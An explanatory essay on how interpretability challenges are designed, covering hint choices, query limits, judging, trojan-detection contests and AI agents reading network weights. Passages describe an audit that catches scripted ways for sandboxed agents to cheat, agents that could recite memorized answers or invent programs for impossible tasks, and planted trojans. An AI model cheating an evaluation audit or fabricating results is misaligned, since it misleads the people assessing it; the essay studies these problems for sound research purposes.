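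Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 of a "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability could succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They reply that an MRI scan shows which brain areas are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. If Amodei wants only that kind of scan, his goal may be compatible with Casper's argument, because scanning a brain doesn't require it to contain a program.

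ARC has tried to define success without mentioning programs. For ARC, explaining a trained model means estimating its loss (the error score that training reduces) from the model's mechanism instead of by sampling its outputs. A long table could count as an explanation if it made the estimate accurate. ARC blames researchers' neglect of very small models on lingering confusion about what "explanation" means. Some of these models have fewer than 1,500 parameters and remain uninterpreted.

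The two-filter account does poorly on a similar test that uses error rates instead of loss. The filters mislabel between 7% and 10% of pairs, so using them to estimate the transformer's error rate would give a figure at least five times the true rate of 1.4%. Goldstein's four neurons do better, with at most 2.7% of pairs wrong, but he computed them from the network's actual activations on every pair. That takes about as much computation as running the network and counting its mistakes.

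## Choices in setting a hidden-rule challenge

Casper's two puzzles gave different results partly because of decisions he made in advance, such as which hints to publish and what to accept as a solution. Organizers of later contests made some of these decisions differently.

### What hints to give

Casper's two most generous hints let solvers avoid the networks. The clue image allowed one person to find the image rule by probing alone, and the picture of the true labels is enough to reconstruct most of the number program without running the transformer. A setter can check for this by asking how far someone would get with the hint but without the weights.

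Jane Street, a trading firm, gave a different kind of hint with a puzzle in February 2025. According to *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the firm published a complete network with one sample input, "vegetable dog", and its output, 0. It suggested that solvers start with the last two layers, which helps only those who look inside the network.

Those layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored targets. For a number v and its target x, the network computes

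max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 · max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1)

This is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only if all 16 match.

In the firm's post, a student named Alex worked this out and read the targets from the biases. He still had to find out how the network turned its input into the 16 numbers. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, and according to ChatGPT, most common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Alex ran some inputs and compared the second-to-last layer with the results of several hash functions, and only MD5 matched.

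Inverting MD5 to find the input was impractical, so the puzzle needed another hint. The description and code suggested that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex tried all 100 million pairs from a list of 10,000 common words, but the list was too short. He found the answer with a longer list.

With this hint, a solver could also have searched without understanding the network, by running pairs of words through it until it output 1. But each run goes through about 2,500 linear layers. Solvers who understood the network could search much faster with ordinary MD5 code, so the hint was more useful to them.

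### Whether the network fits its rule

Casper knowingly released networks that make mistakes, so people working on the transformer challenge could not tell whether the network contained the labeling program. Anyone setting a challenge to test whether a method can recover a program should first make sure that the network contains one.

The surest way to know which algorithm a network carries out is to construct its weights instead of training them. Jane Street's designers set the weights by hand, and Casper noted in his retrospective that many researchers were interested in Tracr, a tool for building networks that carry out a known algorithm. However, constructed weights can look very different from trained ones. Alex immediately saw that all the weights in Jane Street's network were whole numbers and concluded that it had not been trained. Solving such a puzzle is therefore weaker evidence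 that a method would work on trained networks.

Constructing a network doesn't rule out mistakes either. Jane Street's network computed MD5 incorrectly for inputs longer than 32 characters. It had to store the input's length in bytes, which hold numbers up to 255. For a length of 384 bits it should have stored 128 and 1 (128 + 1 × 256), but it stored 384 and 0. Alex spent about two days tracing the bug because he thought it might lead to the solution, then wrote to the firm and learned that it was an accident. The designers could have caught it by comparing the network with ordinary MD5 code at all 55 possible input lengths.

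For one test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) took a middle course. They trained a network to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John using a mechanism they had specified in advance, so they could check which of the network's connections a method identified correctly.

ARC instead made the mistakes part of the question. In its AlgZoo collection, one family of models learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and ARC asks for an explanation of why each model is as accurate as it is. Its smallest example has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's researchers showed from the weights that, where mistakes are possible, the model compares the numbers after multiplying them by factors that are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. It therefore goes wrong only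 when the numbers are almost the same. The geometry gives an error rate of

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

which is very close to the rate they measured. No published account of Casper's transformer derives its 174 mistakes from the weights in this way.

### Whether solvers may run the network freely

Casper set no limit on running the networks. A limit would have made no difference for the transformer, since his hint already showed every output.

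Alejandro Acelas designed three challenges in 2023 that restrict what solvers may do. He modeled them on capture-the-flag contests in computer security, where participants try to recover a recognizable string of text.

| Challenge | What the solver does | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Palindromes | Repairs a small transformer by setting the weights of an attention head that Acelas had zeroed | No gradient descent and no looking at the original weights |
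| Binary addition | Predicts what a transformer does on sequences of 24 tokens, where its task differs from the one on short sequences | No running or simulating the model on more than 9 tokens |
| Key-value pairs | Finds five hidden patterns that make a transformer copy different parts of its input | No batches of more than about 1,000 inputs |

In the key-value challenge, the transformer behaves normally on more than 99.999% of possible inputs, so a solver would need over 100 random batches of 1,000 to expect to see one unusual input. This rarity and the limit on batches together make blind search unattractive. But solvers have the weights on their own computers, so the limits depend on their honesty. Acelas also admits that the limit on batches is hard to define precisely.

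*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) could enforce such limits because its contestants are AI agents. The agents work in a sandbox, and for some tasks they are not allowed to run the network at all. Auditing software tracks their arithmetic and looks for the pattern of a run, in which a program multiplies activations by weights, applies a nonlinear step and multiplies by weights again. A cap on computation would not work, because legitimate analysis of a weight matrix often takes more computation than running the network. When the researchers tested the audit with 29 scripted ways of cheating, it flagged 28 of them in all three trials, and the sandbox blocked the other. It raised no false alarms in 90 honest trials.

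Jane Street didn't need such a rule because its network outputs 0 for almost every input. Gradients don't help either, because if v is more than 1 away from its target, the three terms in the formula above add up to exactly 0, and a small change to the input doesn't change the output. Alex did run the network, but he learned what he did from the hidden layers. People who set puzzles for humans will probably find it easier to copy this design than to enforce query limits.

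### What wins, and who judges

Casper judged the entries himself, so he could still recognize good work when Heimersheim and Hobbhahn submitted a mechanism for the transformer without the program his terms required. The disadvantage is that other entrants could not have known a mechanism alone would win, and some of those who got stuck may have found part of one.

In his retrospective, Casper lists three ways to evaluate interpretability tools. Researchers can use the tools to predict how a system handles new inputs, to control the system by changing its parameters, or to replace it with a simpler reverse-engineered version. His 2023 puzzles were about replacement. Acelas's addition challenge tests prediction, and his palindrome challenge tests control.

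#### Automatic scores

Acelas has solvers submit a labeling function or a file of weights, which a website scores against a hidden test set. This avoids arguments about what counts as a solution, but it only works if solvers can't already see the answers. On Casper's transformer, a copy of the true labels from the hint would have scored 100%, while Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's two filters could not have scored more than about 93%.

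Solvers can check their own answers to Jane Street's puzzle, since the right phrase makes the network output 1. The same is true of the firm's next puzzle, which asked them to put a network's separated layers back in order, given some of its recorded predictions. According to *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026), one solver's account, the correct order should reproduce those predictions almost exactly. Such checks confirm the answer but don't test whether the solver understands what the network computes.

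Mueller and colleagues score methods, not single explanations. A method in one part of their benchmark picks out a circuit, meaning the subset of a network's connections that matter most for a task. They then replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input and compute

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m is the gap between the scores of two candidate answers, and the "empty" network is one with everything replaced. Suppose that m is 4 for the full network and 0 for the empty one. A circuit with m = 3 then has a faithfulness of 0.75, and one with m = 5 has 1.25.

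Whether a faithfulness of 1.25 is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues report two scores, both averaged over circuits of different sizes. One rewards high faithfulness, and the other penalizes any distance from 1. The second would be better for judging explanations of Casper's transformer, because a replica like Goldstein's can be more accurate than the trained network without describing it well.

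#### Human judges

Casper thought future challenges should not use toy problems, and announced a competition on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A commenter objected that toy problems take fewer resources, are open to more people, and let researchers study one difficulty at a time. Casper replied that mechanistic interpretability had been relatively unproductive because of toy problems, cherry-picked tasks and a lack of scalability.

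His new competition, run with colleagues for the 2024 SaTML conference, was about trojans the organizers planted in an image network. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants submitted 10 machine-made images (or other media, such as text) for each of 12 trojans, and 100 contractors used them to try to identify each trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and the record to beat was 49%. The best entry won $4,000.

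In a separate challenge, entrants had to identify four more trojans that the organizers had kept secret. Entrants could use any method but had only one guess per trojan.

| Entry | Method | Rank with the contractors | Secret trojans identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Fine-tuned generator of adversarial features | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Feature embeddings using diffusion | 2 | 3 of 4 |
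| Nicolson | TextCAVs | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Prototype generation | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | SNAFUE | Not listed | 1 of 4 |

Nicolson's method came third with the contractors but identified all four secret trojans. With only four trojans, the difference between identifying three and four could be luck, or an expert may be able to get more out of a method than a contractor who sees only its output. Anyone setting such a challenge therefore has to decide whose understanding it should measure. Entrants could win both challenges without explaining the mechanism by which the network detects a trigger.

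#### Comparison with sampling

ARC's test for an explanation is whether it predicts a model's accuracy as well as random sampling does for the same amount of computation. Its largest case study has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. If someone runs this model on 1,000 random inputs, the typical error of their estimate is

√(0.953 × 0.047 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

so an explanation that uses as much computation as 1,000 runs has to come about that close. A single estimate could be right by chance. ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the resulting models.

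Someone could also cheat by writing an explanation that just states the accuracy. ARC's *Competing with sampling* prevents this by testing the same explanation on many randomly chosen questions about the model. Judges of other contests could copy this by choosing their test questions after entries close.

ARC has not yet met its own standard for the 432-parameter model. Its researchers hand-built a model that does the same task with 99% accuracy, but they could not match most of the trained model's neurons to it and do not count it as an explanation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), another result from ARC, does beat sampling, but on wide, untrained networks.

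### Whether the task is secret or known

Casper kept the task secret so that solvers could not choose a convenient one. Callum McDougall's puzzles, which he made to accompany a course, have the task in their titles. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) lists networks that find the first unique character in a sequence, add numbers, sort lists, compute running totals and decode a Caesar cipher. His problems inspired Bau Lab's 2026 series *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which includes networks that count the distinct symbols in a sequence or find the largest number in a list. The solver has to work out which algorithm the network learned.

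If entrants know the task, they can't win by guessing it from the outputs, and the judge only has to assess the mechanism. This would have avoided the asterisk on Casper's transformer. But someone who knows that a network adds numbers will look for carrying, and may see it where it isn't. Casper had made a similar complaint about earlier research. Known tasks work well for teaching, which is what McDougall designed his for, but they are a weaker test of whether a method can find something unexpected.

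Mueller and colleagues included two of the most studied tasks in the field, the Mary-and-John sentences and simple arithmetic. They chose their other two tasks, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object and grade-school science questions, because researchers had hardly studied how models answer them. They worry that repeated work on the same tasks leads to methods that work only on those tasks. They also keep a private test set, which for the Mary-and-John task contains names and objects not in the public data.

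A network can be hard to explain even when its task is known. ARC's researchers have not fully explained a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number in a list, though any programmer can write a few lines of code that do the same.

### AI agents and published answers

A rule also stays hidden only until it is published. Casper's rules and the winners' solutions have been public since the summer of 2023, so a recent language model may have seen them during training. If an AI agent recovered either rule today, it would be unclear whether the agent had worked it out from the network or remembered it.

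This is now a practical problem because AI systems can do some of this work. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small game-playing networks as text, and it named all four games. Kundu repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on networks he had trained himself, and Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts.

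Kundu's control experiments show why a correct answer can mislead. He gave Claude parts of three language models, one trained on Python code, one on romanized Japanese and one on English, and asked what each had been trained on. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so its correct answers about the English model don't show that it could tell the models apart. When he asked which control task a network had learned, Claude named the standard benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs in 47 of 56 attempts. It did recognize all 10 untrained networks as untrained.

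An agent might make a similar mistake on Casper's transformer. The transformer's inputs have the same form as those of the network that learned modular addition, so an agent that relied on its expectations might answer "modular addition."

The ten reading tasks in *WeightBench* are closer to what Casper intended. Agents get a network's weights but may not run it, and must work out, for example, what environment it was trained in. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. Neither this study nor Kundu's used Casper's networks.

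The agents did much worse at recognizing impossible requests. Some *WeightBench* tasks ask for a change that the researchers consider infeasible because the model never learned the necessary knowledge, and the agent should refuse. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260. These are editing tasks, but the transformer puzzle calls for a similar judgment. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that its program could not be recovered, and an agent that can't tell an impossible task from a difficult one might invent a program instead.

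Solvers have also used AI. Alex asked ChatGPT about hash functions and had Gemini write an MD5 program. The solver in *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed* used Claude Code extensively on the scrambled network, with web search turned off. The solver first paired up the 96 layers of the network's 48 blocks using only the weights, then found the order of the blocks by trial and error in about 13,000 steps. Turning off web search would not help with Casper's puzzles, because a model could still reproduce their answers from its training data.

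#### How to reuse the 2023 format

Marasini and colleagues guard against memorization by training new networks and scrambling the order of their neurons without changing what the networks compute. This stops an agent from remembering where something is in a network. It would not protect Casper's puzzles, because an agent could still remember the hidden rule.

A setter would need new rules, which are easy to make for the transformer challenge. Changing the exponent 1.5, the divisor 8 or the constants 200 and 600 gives a different program of the same kind. An agent that reported the old numbers for a network trained on the new program would be reciting them from memory. A network trained on random labels would be a useful control, since the correct answer is that there is no rule to find.

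Published solutions are also unreliable as answer keys. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from an agent built from Claude Opus 4.1 with those of human researchers on six published analyses. The agent seemed competitive, but there was evidence that the model had memorized at least one of the analyses. Some of the human explanations were also questionable. Researchers had labeled one attention head a "previous-token" head, but in a test on 150 examples it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The problem would be worse for Casper's transformer, because a judge would have to choose between two published accounts that disagree about attention.

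The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current mechanistic tools have not clearly helped interpretability agents. Anyone using a contest to test such tools should therefore run the same agent with and without them.

### How to count failed attempts

Casper doesn't say how many people told him they were stuck on the puzzles, and others may have given up without writing to him. The results show that a strong team could solve the puzzles, but not how often people failed or which methods those people tried. Casper had criticized other researchers for a similar omission.

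Other contests have similar gaps. Jane Street says that its puzzle was neither impossibly hard nor so easy that it drew a great many answers, but it gives no figures. Alex heard about it from a roommate who had given up after two nights. The five successful entries in the SaTML challenge identified 15 of a possible 20 secret trojans, but the organizers list only successful entries, so anyone who got all four wrong would not appear. Acelas had made only preliminary attempts at his two harder challenges and thought they might be intractable. He suggested that this could teach people about the limits of the field, but it can do so only if somebody records the failures.

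ARC was more open about its own failures. It describes three models in detail and says which ones it understands and which one it failed to explain after substantial effort.

Failures are easier to count when the contestants are agents. Kundu wrote down his grading rules before each experiment and reported the number of successes out of all attempts. Marasini and colleagues give a run a score of 0 if it ends without a valid submission, or if their audit flags it and nobody has reviewed it yet. The audit flagged 39 of 312 runs and nobody had reviewed any of them, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether an agent failed or was wrongly flagged.

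A contest for people could come close to this by asking solvers to register before they download the weights and to report their hours and methods when they stop. Some wouldn't reply, but the organizers would still know how many had started. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's estimate of their own hours would be more informative if readers could compare it with the hours of those who got stuck. If most of those people gave up after an evening, the puzzles might only have needed patience, but several failures after a full week would suggest that the winners had skills or luck that the others lacked.
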